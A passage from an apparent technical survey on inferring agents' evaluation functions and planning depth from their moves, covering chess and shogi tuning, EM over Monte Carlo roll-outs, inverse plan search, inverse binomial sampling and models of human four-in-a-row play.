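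Even when the learner had Falcon's scores, Falcon's search affected what it learned. The scores came from a two-ply search, while the learner's function scored each position without searching. The learner was therefore fitting Falcon's backed-up values rather than the evaluation function that Falcon applied at the end of its search. Suppose Falcon's function had no term for an undefended pawn, but its search often found that the opponent could take one. The best-fitting function might then include a penalty for undefended pawns. David and colleagues suggest that something like this, along with the greater speed of a smaller function, may explain why the copy slightly outplayed the original.

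The same group then turned to human players. *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017) notes that a human game provides the move but not the score behind it. In *Simulating Human Grandmasters*, David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017) used one position from each of 10,000 games, always with the eventual winner to move. They rewarded sets of weights that led a one-ply search to pick the grandmaster's move. The best set matched 32.4% of the training moves.

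Ten runs from different random starts produced programs of similar strength but with different weights and somewhat different styles of play. David and colleagues then evolved these ten programs further by having them compete with each other, and the final program outperformed Crafty, a strong chess program. Part of its strength therefore came from games between programs, which carry no information about grandmasters. Preliminary attempts to train on one grandmaster's games brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that a one-ply search can capture only a "generic" grandmaster style.

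### What the fitted function absorbs

None of the human experts searched the way these programs did. Samuel remarked that strong checkers players seemed to jump from one aspect of a position to another without completing any line of reasoning. Many of the shogi professionals had hours for their games, while Hoki and Kaneko's training search looked one ply ahead and then considered only captures. When the program's search misses something the expert saw, the fitting procedure can reproduce the expert's move only by changing the evaluation function.

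The observer who assumed a one-step search at the fork between L and R made the same kind of change, ranking $s_R$ above $s_L$ although the agent's own function ranked them the other way. The fitted scores resemble the agent's backed-up values because they include the effect of the search's second step.

This does not harm playing strength, and often improves it. Suppose a grandmaster counts only material, but often calculates that an isolated pawn will fall six moves later. A program that cannot search that far will match the grandmaster's moves better if it gives isolated pawns a penalty. The penalty accounts for losses beyond the program's search depth, and the program can still add its own search. Hoki and Kaneko found that functions fitted with a shallow search remained effective in deeper ones. With the same evaluation function, a version that searched one ply further won around 80%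 of its games.

As an account of the grandmaster's thinking, however, the penalty is wrong. The grandmaster has no objection to isolated pawns as such, and will happily accept one when calculation shows that it is safe. An observer who trusted the fitted function would expect reluctance. That observer would also misjudge what the grandmaster does when short of time, since the penalty stands for calculation that the grandmaster may then have to skip. (Whether even the correct evaluation function would reveal what the player values is a separate matter.)

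In the shogi experiments, the fitted evaluation function depended on the search the observer assumed. Hoki and Kaneko fitted the 13 piece values many times from random starting points, with a nominal search depth of one or two. The functions fitted at depth two were on average 58 rating points stronger. The experts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the procedure. Different starting points also led to different solutions at each depth, though at depth one these all pointed in broadly similar directions.

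In another experiment, Hoki and Kaneko trained on games by amateurs instead of professionals. The resulting programs won between 33% and 43% of their games against the version trained on expert games, and stronger amateurs' games generally produced stronger programs. The fitted function clearly reflects something about the players. But a weak amateur may judge positions badly or calculate too little, and either fault would produce a worse function when the observer uses the same search to fit every player's games.

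People's explicit judgements of positions seem to depend partly on calculation too. Gomboc and colleagues compared 649,698 published assessments of chess positions, such as "white has an edge", with scores from the chess program Crafty. They measured whether the assessments and scores ranked pairs of positions in the same order, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no association. Agreement rose from 0.21 when Crafty searched one ply to 0.58 when it searched seven. To reproduce those judgements without search, a function would have to encode much of what the annotators had worked out by looking ahead.

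Programmers have ways to limit the absorption. Following captures to a quiet position removes the crudest errors. The Deep Thought team also discarded comparisons in which the score changed by more than half a pawn, because they thought the search had probably found something the evaluation function could not express. They got better results from deeper tuning searches, as Gomboc and colleagues later did, but computing time limited the team's tuning searches to three plies, while the machine searched nine or more. These measures reduce the gap between the program's search and the expert's by an unknown amount, because nobody has measured the expert's search.

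A fitted function can match the expert's moves either by copying the expert's judgement or by absorbing the results of the expert's calculation, so better agreement does not show that the gap has closed. Agreement is also an unreliable guide to strength. The Deep Thought team concluded that maximising agreement and playing better were "not really the same thing". When Gomboc and colleagues tuned Crafty's weights to match human assessments, starting from the program's default values, agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.51, but the tuned program scored only 42.5% against the original. Hoki and Kaneko, with far more data and a better-behaved objective, found that agreement and strength mostly rose together. For later chess systems built to predict human moves, agreement is the goal rather than a means to strength.

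A direct test of recovery would need an expert whose evaluation function is already known. One could record a program's moves, fit one evaluation function using the program's own search and another using a shallower search, and compare both with the original. Falcon would have suited this test, but David, Koppel and Netanyahu treated its parameters as unknown and compared the two programs by their scores, their results in games and the tactical problems they solved.

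## Averaging over the searches the agent might have run

A program with a fixed search returns the same move every time it searches the same position. An agent that searches partly at random might consider a good move on one occasion and miss it on another, so the observer again has to sum over many possible planning runs.

To average over runs, the observer must still know how the agent picks continuations, how many it tries and how it uses the results, but doesn't know which continuations the agent happened to try. Loftin and Roberts worked out how to fit an evaluation function under these conditions for an agent that uses Monte Carlo search, which samples continuations at random.

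### A search made of random roll-outs

Their agent makes $K$ roll-outs of $T$ actions each and credits every action with the score of the state where its roll-out ended. The evaluation function $f_\theta$ gives that score, and the observer fits its parameters $\theta$. Their example of $f_\theta$ is a small neural network whose inputs are hand-chosen yes-or-no features of the state.

Write $q_i(s,a)$ for the average score that action $a$ in state $s$ has received before step $i$ of the run. At each simulated step the agent picks an action with probability

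$$p(a|s,i) = \frac{e^{q_i(s,a)/\alpha_i}}{\sum_{a'} e^{q_i(s,a')/\alpha_i}}.$$

This is the softmax rule with $\beta = 1/\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random. If the temperature falls during the search, later roll-outs concentrate on actions that have scored well. After the last roll-out, the agent chooses its real action by the same rule, using the final averages and a temperature $\lambda$.

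The evaluation function therefore affects the action both by steering the search and by deciding the final comparison. To simulate the search, the observer also needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Loftin and Roberts would learn this model beforehand from the same records, and they assume that the agent's model is about as accurate as the learned one.

### Two roll-outs, worked through

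Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ lead to states that the agent scores at 1 and 0. The agent makes two roll-outs of one action each, and all temperatures are 1. An untried action has no average yet, so we set its average to 0.

The first roll-out is then a coin toss. If it tries $a$, that action's average rises to 1, and the second roll-out tries $a$ again with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. If the first roll-out tries $b$, the average for $b$ is 0, the same as for the untried $a$, and the second roll-out is another coin toss. This gives four possible runs:

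| Actions tried, in order | Probability of the run | Chance that the agent then picks $a$ | Probability of the run once the observer sees $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $a$ | 0.366 | 0.731 | 0.397 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0.134 | 0.731 | 0.146 |
| $b$, $a$ | 0.250 | 0.731 | 0.271 |
| $b$, $b$ | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.186 |

Multiplying the second column by the third and summing the results gives a probability of about 0.673 that the agent picks $a$. A noisily optimal agent with the same scores would pick $a$ with probability 0.731. The probability is lower here because a quarter of the time the agent never tries $a$ and chooses at random. An observer who ignored the search would infer from 0.673 that the two scores differ by 0.72, when they differ by 1.

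The observed action also changes what the observer should believe about the run. Seeing $a$ lowers the probability that the agent never tried it from 0.25 to about 0.186, and seeing $b$ raises that probability to about 0.383. So a choice of $b$ is only partly evidence that the agent scores $b$'s state higher, because it is also evidence that the agent overlooked $a$.

The starting value for untried actions affects the agent's choices. Raising both scores by 1, to 2 and 1, lowers the chance of $a$ to about 0.628, because whichever action the agent tries first now looks better than the untried one and the search tends to stay with it. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, adding a constant to every score would not change behaviour. An observer who assumes the wrong starting value will distort the inferred scores to compensate.

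### Treating the runs as missing data

Four runs are easy to list, but with 10 actions and five roll-outs of three actions each, there are $10^{15}$ possible sequences of simulated choices behind every real one. Loftin and Roberts avoid listing them by using expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. EM alternates between filling in the missing data using the current parameters and improving the parameters as if the filled-in data were real.

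Let $\theta_n$ be the current estimate. The next estimate should increase

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau_i \sim p(\tau|s_i,a_i,\theta_n)}\big[\ln p(\tau_i,a_i|s_i,\theta)\big],$$

which is the average log-probability of the recorded actions together with their runs, where the runs are drawn according to how plausible they are under $\theta_n$. Any change to $\theta$ that increases this quantity increases the log-likelihood of the recorded actions by at least as much. The observer can therefore stop after a few small improvements and draw new runs.

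#### Drawing runs that fit the action

The expectation step needs runs from the distribution in the last column of the table. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\tau|s,a,\theta) = \frac{p(\tau|s,\theta)\,p(a|\tau,s,\theta)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau'|s,\theta)\,p(a|\tau',s,\theta)}.$$

The formula printed in the proposal omits $p(\tau'|s,\theta)$ from the denominator. With that formula, the probabilities of the four runs in the worked case would add up to 0.25 instead of 1. The error does not affect the algorithm, because the denominator is the same for every run and the sampling method never computes it.

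That method is rejection sampling. The observer simulates a run with the current parameters, ignoring the recorded action, and then keeps it with probability $p(a|\tau,s,\theta)/C$, where $C$ is at least as large as any value the numerator can take. Runs that make the recorded action likely survive more often, in exactly the right proportion. If all scores lie between $c$ and $d$, the recorded action is most probable when its average is $d$ and every other action's average is $c$. With $|A|$ available actions this gives

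$$C = \frac{1}{1+(|A|-1)\,e^{-(d-c)/\lambda}}.$$

In the worked case, $C$ is 0.731. When the recorded action is $a$, the observer keeps every run that tried $a$ and keeps a run that tried only $b$ with probability 0.684. The observer repeats this until each recorded action has enough runs.

Early in the fitting, this can waste most of the work. A randomly chosen $\theta$ gives the recorded action a probability of about $1/|A|$. An agent that reliably takes its best action needs a low $\lambda$, which brings $C$ close to 1. The observer would then reject about nine runs in ten when there are ten actions. Loftin and Roberts propose starting with a higher temperature. To keep a share $\rho$ of the runs on average, set

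$$\rho = \frac{1}{|A|}\Big[1+(|A|-1)\,e^{-(d-c)/\lambda_0}\Big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_0 = \frac{d-c}{\ln(|A|-1)-\ln(\rho|A|-1)}.$$

With 10 actions, scores between 0 and 1 and a target of one half, $\lambda_0 = 1/(\ln 9 - \ln 4)$, or about 1.23. The observer then fits $\lambda$ along with $\theta$. Fitting the temperature can also help explain contradictory records, such as different actions in identical states, which might otherwise require a strangely shaped evaluation function.

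#### Improving the scores

Once the runs are filled in, nothing about the search is hidden. The log-probability of a run is a sum over its simulated choices and the real choice at the end, plus terms for the transitions, which don't depend on $\theta$. Each choice contributes

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(a_i|s_i,i) = \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\Big[\nabla_\theta q_i(s_i,a_i) - \sum_{a'} p(a'|s_i,i)\,\nabla_\theta q_i(s_i,a')\Big].$$

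Since $q_i$ is an average of $f_\theta$ over the last states of earlier roll-outs, its gradient is the average of the gradients of $f_\theta$ at those states. The update raises the scores of states that entered the averages for the chosen actions and lowers the scores of states that entered the averages for the alternatives. This update works for any differentiable $f_\theta$, including a neural network. The observer can skip choices made in states that the run had not visited before, including every choice in the first roll-out, because there were no averages to base them on.

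In the worked case, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of $a$'s state is 0.22 if the observer sees $a$ and −0.45 if the observer sees $b$. A softmax model without a search would give 0.27 and −0.73. A choice of $b$ counts much less against $a$'s state when the model includes the search, because the agent may never have tried $a$.

The 2015 proposal included no experiments, and no published implementation appears to have followed. Nobody has therefore shown whether the method recovers a known evaluation function or how many runs it needs. EM climbs towards the nearest peak of the likelihood, so different random starts could produce different functions. The observer also has to choose $K$ and $T$ in advance, whereas other methods infer the extent of the search.

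### Following one plan through several actions

Loftin and Roberts assign a separate planning run to every recorded action. But someone who has worked out a route usually follows it for a while before planning again, so a single run can explain several actions. Tan Zhi-Xuan and four colleagues allowed for this in sequential inverse plan search, which they describe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

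Their agent uses a noisy version of the search algorithm A\*, which ranks each state it could explore next by the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the cost still to go. Standard A\* always explores the state with the lowest total, while this agent picks at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the total rises. It stops searching after exploring a randomly drawn number of states, which averaged 38 in the experiments. It then carries out its partial plan and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

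The estimate of the remaining cost to the goal acts as an evaluation function, where lower scores are better. The observer knows this estimate for every possible goal. In a maze, it might be the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the target, ignoring walls. The observer has to infer the goal, so the method chooses among a few given evaluation functions instead of fitting an unknown one.

The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a plan for reaching it:

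1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior.
2. At each time step, extend a particle's plan by running the planner, but only if the existing plan does not cover the current situation.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, given the state its plan predicted.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new collection in proportion to the weights.

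A goal's share of the total weight approximates its probability. Step 3 allows for noise in the observations, so a plan that is slightly off does not lose all its weight at once. For very poor plans, the researchers added "rejuvenation" moves, which propose a new goal for a particle or replan from the point where its plan went wrong.

Sequential inverse plan search and a Boltzmann model can infer different goals when an agent turns back or gets stuck. In one maze, an agent seeking a blue gem picked up one key, set off, and then went back for a second key it also needed. Sequential inverse plan search switched to the blue gem once the agent turned round. A Bayesian IRL model continued to favour a yellow gem, even with advance access to the states the agent would visit, because random action noise makes undoing earlier steps fairly likely. In another maze, the agent used its only key to open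 the first door on the way to the blue gem, without first collecting two other keys it needed, and could then no longer reach the gem. Sequential inverse plan search still identified the blue gem as the goal, while the Bayesian IRL model favoured a red one.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks. An agent drove a taxi passenger to a destination, collected a gem from a maze with locked doors, stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, or attacked a set of computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, with average computing time per step:

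| Task | Possible goals | Plan search | Time | Bayesian IRL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 2.6 s | 92% | 0.16 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 0.86 s | 33% | 154 s |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 4.2 s | 56% | 64 s |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 28 s | 5% | 1,069 s |

Bayesian IRL has to compute the value of actions across the whole state space for every goal. This is easy for the taxi task, which has 125 states, but infeasible for the server task, which has about $10^{30}$. On the gem and server tasks, its accuracy was no better than guessing. But a version of Bayesian IRL with advance access to the agent's states beat plan search on all four tasks at this stage. The benefit of modelling partial plans here was mostly computational, except in cases like the two mazes. The test also favoured plan search, because the suboptimal agents used the same planner and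 settings that the observer assumed.

In a harder test, on plans made by five volunteers, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. In a separate small pilot study, its probabilities correlated more strongly with people's guesses about an agent's goal than Bayesian IRL's did (0.89 versus 0.51).

An observer could in principle give each particle a set of evaluation weights instead of a goal. But 30 particles, which are enough to cover three goals ten times over, would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible values of a dozen weights.

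### Simulating until the action matches

Some searches are easy to simulate but have no usable formula for the probability of a run. The model of four-in-a-row players described earlier prunes weak moves, overlooks patterns at random and adds noise to its scores. To compute the probability of a move, an observer would have to sum over every tree the model could build. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) estimates the log-likelihood of such a model by simulation alone.

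One way to estimate the probability of a recorded move is to simulate the agent a fixed number of times, $M$, and count how often it makes that move. If it never does, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding 1 to both the number of matches and the number of simulations avoids this but leaves a bias. For a move with a true probability of 0.01, the log-probability is −4.61, while the corrected estimate from ten simulations averages about −2.33. Surprising moves look much less surprising than they are, so the fitted agent is too consistent. No other correction would remove the bias entirely, because with $M$ fixed, the average of any estimate is a polynomial in the true probability $p$, and no polynomial equals $\ln p$.

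Inverse binomial sampling lets the number of simulations vary. For each recorded move, the observer simulates the agent until it makes that move. If the match comes on simulation $K$, the estimate of $\ln p$ is

$$\hat{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

so a match on the first attempt gives 0, on the second −1, and on the third −1.5. To see why the average is right, note that the term $1/k$ enters the sum only if the first $k$ simulations all fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

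$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{L}] = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k} = \ln p,$$

where the last step is the Taylor series of the logarithm. In the two-roll-out example, the estimate for a recorded $b$ averages −1.12, the logarithm of 0.327, although the observer never lists the four runs.

The estimate is noisy, but its variance never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, however rare the move. Noise is also less harmful than bias, because over $n$ recorded moves the standard deviation of the total grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while a bias grows with $n$. An optimiser can average out noise by comparing nearby parameter values, but it cannot detect a bias.

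The mathematics of inverse binomial sampling goes back to the 1940s and 1950s. van Opheusden and colleagues turned it into a practical method and tested it, including on the four-in-a-row model. In that test, they simulated moves in 100 positions at a time and tried to recover three settings: the noise in the scores, the threshold for pruning moves, and the rate at which the player overlooks patterns. A fixed sample of 100 simulations underestimated the noise, while inverse binomial sampling recovered it accurately with about a quarter as many. Estimates of the overlooking rate drifted towards 0.25, the middle of the range given to the optimiser, probably because the data did little to constrain it. The weights of the evaluation function and the size of the search tree were fixed throughout, so the test shows that the method can recover features of a search when the evaluation is known, but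 not that it can recover both together.

If the simulated agent can never make the recorded move, the procedure runs forever. Observers prevent this by setting a limit or by assuming that the agent occasionally moves at random.

### Inferring a task from a few demonstrations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the same idea to robots that learn a task from one to three demonstrations. The method infers a short Python program that takes a description of the scene and returns goals, their order, and constraints such as keeping a mug upright. A vision-language model proposes candidate programs, and a planner scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would be if the program described the person's aim.

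The score sums over outline plans, such as "pick up the mug, place it on the coaster". Each outline counts according to how likely the person was to choose it and to carry it out with the observed movements. To estimate how attractive an outline is, the planner samples $N$ ways of executing it, with costs $c_j$, and computes

$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\beta c_j}\,\mathbf{1}_j\Big],$$

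where $\mathbf{1}_j$ is 1 if execution $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. People are more likely to choose outlines with low $F$. Suppose that one outline succeeds in only one of 100 samples, at no cost, and another succeeds every time at a cost of 2. With $\beta = 1$, $F$ is 4.6 for the first and 2 for the second. The model therefore expects people to prefer a reliable plan to one that depends on a lucky execution.

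The planner also samples outlines the person could have used but didn't, because a detour past the sink suggests an errand there only if a more direct route was open. The scores go back to the vision-language model, which revises its programs over several rounds.

On two-dimensional puzzles about moving shapes, programs inferred from three demonstrations succeeded in 59% of new scenes for the simpler, spatial tasks, compared with 22% for the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. With one demonstration, the rates were 30% and 19%. On tasks with conditions or counting, they were 24% and 14% after three demonstrations. In tests with a real robot arm, the method raised the success rate over planning with a vision-language model alone by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. These tests counted a success if the planned behaviour would meet the person's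 aim in a new scene, even if the arm dropped an object. They covered only four tasks, and the method found the right program for three of them.

Unlike sequential inverse plan search, this method cannot infer the intended goal from a failed attempt. A demonstration that never reaches a goal has zero probability under the program that describes that goal. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the method rules out placing the mug on the coaster as the goal. Zandonati and colleagues accept this limitation because assigning zero probability lets them reject many programs with a quick check instead of a full round of planning.

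### What the averaging costs

Both inverse binomial sampling and rejection sampling take longer for unlikely actions. An action with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ simulations on average before one matches. If the observer's model is correct, the agent takes each action with that same probability $p$, so the expected number of simulations per recorded action is

$$\sum_a p(a)\times\frac{1}{p(a)} = |A|,$$

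the number of actions the agent might take. This holds whether the agent is erratic or nearly always picks the same action. A decisive agent makes most simulations match at once, but its rare lapses take up the time saved. The published figures are close to this. In a task with two possible responses, van Opheusden and colleagues needed 2.22 simulations per response. On the partly filled four-in-a-row board of 36 squares, they needed about 27 per move.

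The rejection sampling that Loftin and Roberts propose needs $C|A|$ simulated runs for each one it keeps. With ten actions, that is two runs at the starting temperature of 1.23 and close to ten when the temperature is low. As the evaluation function improves and the temperature falls, the average number of runs rises because rare actions need so many. Acceptance stays high, as Loftin and Roberts hope, only for typical actions.

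Suppose an observer has 1,000 recorded actions with ten options each, and the agent makes 100 roll-outs of five actions. If the observer keeps ten runs per record, each round of EM takes between 10 million and 50 million simulated choices. Inverse binomial sampling takes about 5 million for one estimate of the likelihood, but that estimate is a single noisy number that doesn't show how to change the parameters to improve the fit. The optimiser that van Opheusden and colleagues recommend typically needs a few hundred to a few thousand such estimates, which brings the total to a billion choices or more. EM provides a direction of improvement for every parameter at once, so it should suit an evaluation function with many weights. However, it requires a search whose choice probabilities have a formula and change smoothly with the weights. Inverse binomial sampling needs only a working simulator,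 and is the natural choice when the search prunes or skips moves and has few unknown settings.

Sequential inverse plan search saves work by reusing plans, calling the planner for a particle only when that particle's plan runs out. On the server task it examined about 13,000 states, against 250,000 for Bayesian IRL. Rational Inverse Reasoning's simulations require the most computation, because each one has to find grasps and collision-free movements for a robot arm. The method also needs many executions of each outline to estimate $F$, whereas an ordinary robot planner can stop at the first plan that works. Zandonati and colleagues run the executions in parallel on graphics processors and store the results, so that programs that set the same task in a scene can share them.

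## Inferring how far the agent looked ahead along with its evaluation

Averaging over planning runs works only if the observer already knows how many roll-outs the agent makes and how long they are. These numbers aren't known for people, and they vary with the person, the situation and the time available. Several researchers therefore estimate the extent of the search together with the evaluation function, using the same actions.

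Depth is fairly easy to estimate when the observer knows what the agent wants. Eluchans and colleagues told their participants to collect every gem, so the researchers could compare planners that differed only in depth. When the evaluation function is also unknown, the observer has to separate its effect from the effect of the search.

At the fork between L and R, an agent that takes R may have looked two steps ahead, or it may have looked one step ahead and scored $s_R$ above $s_L$. A second fork can help. Suppose the scores depend only on visible features, and the agent later chooses between two states that look like $s_L$ and $s_R$ but end the game at once. Apart from random slips, a one-step planner has to choose the same way at both forks, because it compares the same two scores. If the agent took R at the first fork and the state resembling $s_L$ at the second, it must have looked further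 at the first. This inference depends on the assumption that one simple evaluation function covers both forks. (Whether actions can separate depth from evaluation without such assumptions is a further question.)

### Summing over budgets

Jacob and colleagues call the unknown amount of computation a latent inference budget. Before each action their agent draws a budget $b$ from a distribution with parameters $\eta$, searches until the budget runs out, and then chooses. The observer doesn't see the budget and therefore sums over it:

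$$P(a|s) = \sum_b p(b|\eta)\,\pi(a|s;R_\theta,b).$$

Here $\pi(a|s;R_\theta,b)$ is the probability that an agent with rewards $R_\theta$ and budget $b$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The observer looks for the $\theta$ and $\eta$ that make the whole record most probable. People can share $\theta$ but differ in $\eta$, like chess players who all want to win but calculate to different depths.

Suppose the observer knows the scores at the fork and gives depths one and two a probability of one half each. The agent chooses R with probability 0.27 if it looks one step ahead and 0.99 if it looks two, so the model gives R a probability of 0.63. If the agent chooses R once, the probability that it looked two steps ahead on that occasion rises to 0.79. If it chooses R ten times in a row, the best-fitting $\eta$ puts all the weight on depth two.

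Jacob and colleagues compute the sum without running a separate search for every possible budget. They assume the agent plans with an *anytime algorithm*, one that can stop at any point and still give an answer. Breadth-first search of a maze is an example. To get from depth four to depth five, it adds the squares next to those it has already reached, so a search to depth 20 produces the results for every smaller depth along the way. If every step takes the same amount of computation, the observer does 20 steps instead of the 210 needed for 20 separate searches. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time, has the same property.

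### Mazes, colours and chess

The maze test used the simulated maze-walkers mentioned earlier, so the researchers knew the right answers. The walkers' budgets, meaning the number of steps they looked ahead, ranged from 1 to 20. Each maze had five exits with different rewards, and the walkers scored a position by averaging these rewards, with less weight on distant exits. The observer's model had the correct search algorithm and form of evaluation function, and had to infer only the rewards and the budgets.

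It predicted 44% of the actions in states held out from fitting. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and models that assumed a fixed budget of 20 steps or zero steps predicted 16% and 5%. An agent in a maze has four directions to choose from, so random guessing would score about 25%, which is higher than any of these other models. Much of the gap therefore comes from how badly the other models failed on these agents.

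The inferred budgets matched the true ones almost perfectly. Some of the remaining prediction errors must have come from the agents' choices, which were partly random because they followed the softmax rule, although Jacob and colleagues suggest that the errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. If the rewards account for the rest, the method was better at finding how far the agents looked ahead than what they wanted, although value learning is mainly concerned with what they wanted.

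A second test applied the idea to language, using a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker uses the ordinary name, but one who considers how the listener will interpret the word might call a purple "blue" because another of the colours is a more obvious purple. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning. From 948 games between people, the model inferred that the least successful players spoke literally, that more successful ones sometimes reasoned about the listener, and that speakers did so only when the colours were hardest to tell apart. These budgets are plausible, but they hardly improved prediction. When the researchers grouped games by the players' skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly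 worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

For chess, the researchers trained a neural network on about six million moves from human games to suggest moves and estimate the value of positions. They then kept its value function and fitted only the budgets, the number of positions a player adds to a Monte Carlo search tree, on a smaller set of about 75,000 moves. With a separate distribution of budgets for each range of player ratings, the model predicted 44.17% of moves. The best earlier method, which instead varies how closely the search follows the network's first suggestions, predicted 43.77% with the same grouping and 43.84% with moves grouped by the opponent's rating. The network without search predicted 42.06%, and adding search with a fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.64%, so most of the improvement came from including search at all.

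The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as real budgets probably would. But every player in the model has the same value function. Weak players presumably judge positions less well than strong ones, and the model can represent this only as a smaller budget. The shogi programs trained on amateur games had the opposite problem. They used the same search for everyone, so they could represent differences between players only in the evaluation function.

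### Fitting evaluation and search to one player

van Opheusden and colleagues let both parts vary from player to player. In their game, two people take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ unfinished positions, too many to search completely, but its rules are simple enough for a short evaluation function. From Black's side, it is

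$$V(s)=w_c V_c(s)+c_B\sum_i w_i f_i(s,\text{Black})-c_W\sum_i w_i f_i(s,\text{White})+\varepsilon.$$

$V_c$ measures how much closer Black's pieces are to the centre than White's. The $f_i$ count four patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to make four in a row, two separated pieces with the same room, three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. The factors $c_B$ and $c_W$ multiply the patterns of the player about to move by a constant $C$ and leave the other player's unchanged. They are needed because the player about to move can turn three in a row into a winning four, but can still block the opponent's three. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise.

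The model chooses a move as follows:

1. Overlook each pattern on the board with probability $\delta$, for the whole of this search.
2. Go to the end of the best line of play found so far and score the position after every legal move there.
3. Discard moves that score more than a threshold $\theta$ below the best one.
4. Carry the scores back along the line by the minimax rule.
5. Stop with probability $\gamma$, or return to step 2.

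In the researchers' illustration, a move's score falls from 2.3 to 0.3 when the model considers the opponent's replies and finds the best one. The model then continues with whichever line now looks best, so it searches some branches much further than others. It also makes a completely random move with a small probability $\lambda$.

The observer therefore has ten unknowns for each player: five weights, $C$, and the four settings $\theta$, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$. The size of the noise is not an unknown, because doubling the noise, the weights and the threshold together would leave the player's moves unchanged. The researchers measure depth from the tree that the fitted model builds, so it is not an unknown either. They obtain the likelihoods by inverse binomial sampling.

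The researchers compared this model with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the evaluation function, the tree search and the overlooked patterns to predict people's moves. To test the model beyond the moves it was fitted to, they had 40 participants play against the computer and then rate their winning chances in 84 positions on a seven-point scale. The model, fitted only to a participant's moves, predicted these ratings with an average correlation of 0.38. When participants chose between two moves in positions selected to be difficult, it predicted 58.6% of their choices, where chance would give 50%. Its predictions also correlated with how long players thought (0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). The fitted functions capture part of how people judge positions but leave much of the variation in their ratings unexplained.

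#### What changes with practice

Thirty people played over five sessions. Their fitted depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their evaluation functions did not improve, and the correlation between the scores they gave positions and the positions' true values fell slightly. Players gained about 90 rating points on average. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, while the change in evaluation lowered their ratings by about 7.

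The results were a little different for 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. Over 100 games they searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns, but their evaluation functions also improved. These had started out worse, correlating at 0.48 with the true values, compared with 0.53 in the laboratory. Both groups became stronger players, and only the fitted model showed that they had learned partly different things.

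To check the depth measure, the researchers gave another 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Extra time should lengthen the search without changing the evaluation function. Fitted depth rose by about 0.04 moves for each extra second, and the quality of the evaluation function showed no reliable change. The players got no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns when they had more time. The rise in fitted depth is good evidence that it tracks the amount of search, because the experimenters controlled the thinking time.

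A player may also use features that the model lacks. Someone who has learned to recognise a subtle trap can avoid it without looking ahead, and the improvement could appear in the fitted model as deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that depth and weights are "not confusable" for features the model includes, and that the effect of expertise persists across alternative versions of the model. They accept that they cannot rule out that players use other features.

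The absolute depth is less certain than its increase with expertise. In the best fits, players look four to six moves ahead, which is more than players themselves report and more than some earlier studies found. This is partly because the model stops at random in step 5 and often keeps searching after its decision is settled, while people seem to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. When the researchers gave the model a similar stopping rule, its estimates of depth fell. The threshold for that rule cannot be inferred from players' choices, because search that leaves the decision unchanged has no effect on the move. Depth still increased with expertise across a range of thresholds.

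*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) uses the fitted four-in-a-row model to find which parts of planning suffer when a region at the front of the brain is damaged. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* adapts the model to represent an expert, and compares it with a simpler, shallower model of how people approach a game that is new to them. The expert model searches for 636 iterations, the average in the data of van Opheusden and colleagues, and reaches a depth of about five. The four-in-a-row model still fails to predict most individual moves, and some of that variation may be impossible for any model to predict. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large set of games to estimate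 how predictable the moves are, and so how much a better model of planning could improve the predictions.

### One horizon for every traveller

For large amounts of data, a single depth for everyone is much cheaper. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred route preferences from 110 million trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Their method has a planning horizon $H$. It begins by computing $v^{(0)}(s)$, the reward of the best route from each road segment $s$ to the destination, and then repeats two steps $H$ times:

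$$Q^{(h)}(s,a)=r(s,a)+v^{(h-1)}(s'),\qquad v^{(h)}(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q^{(h)}(s,a)}.$$

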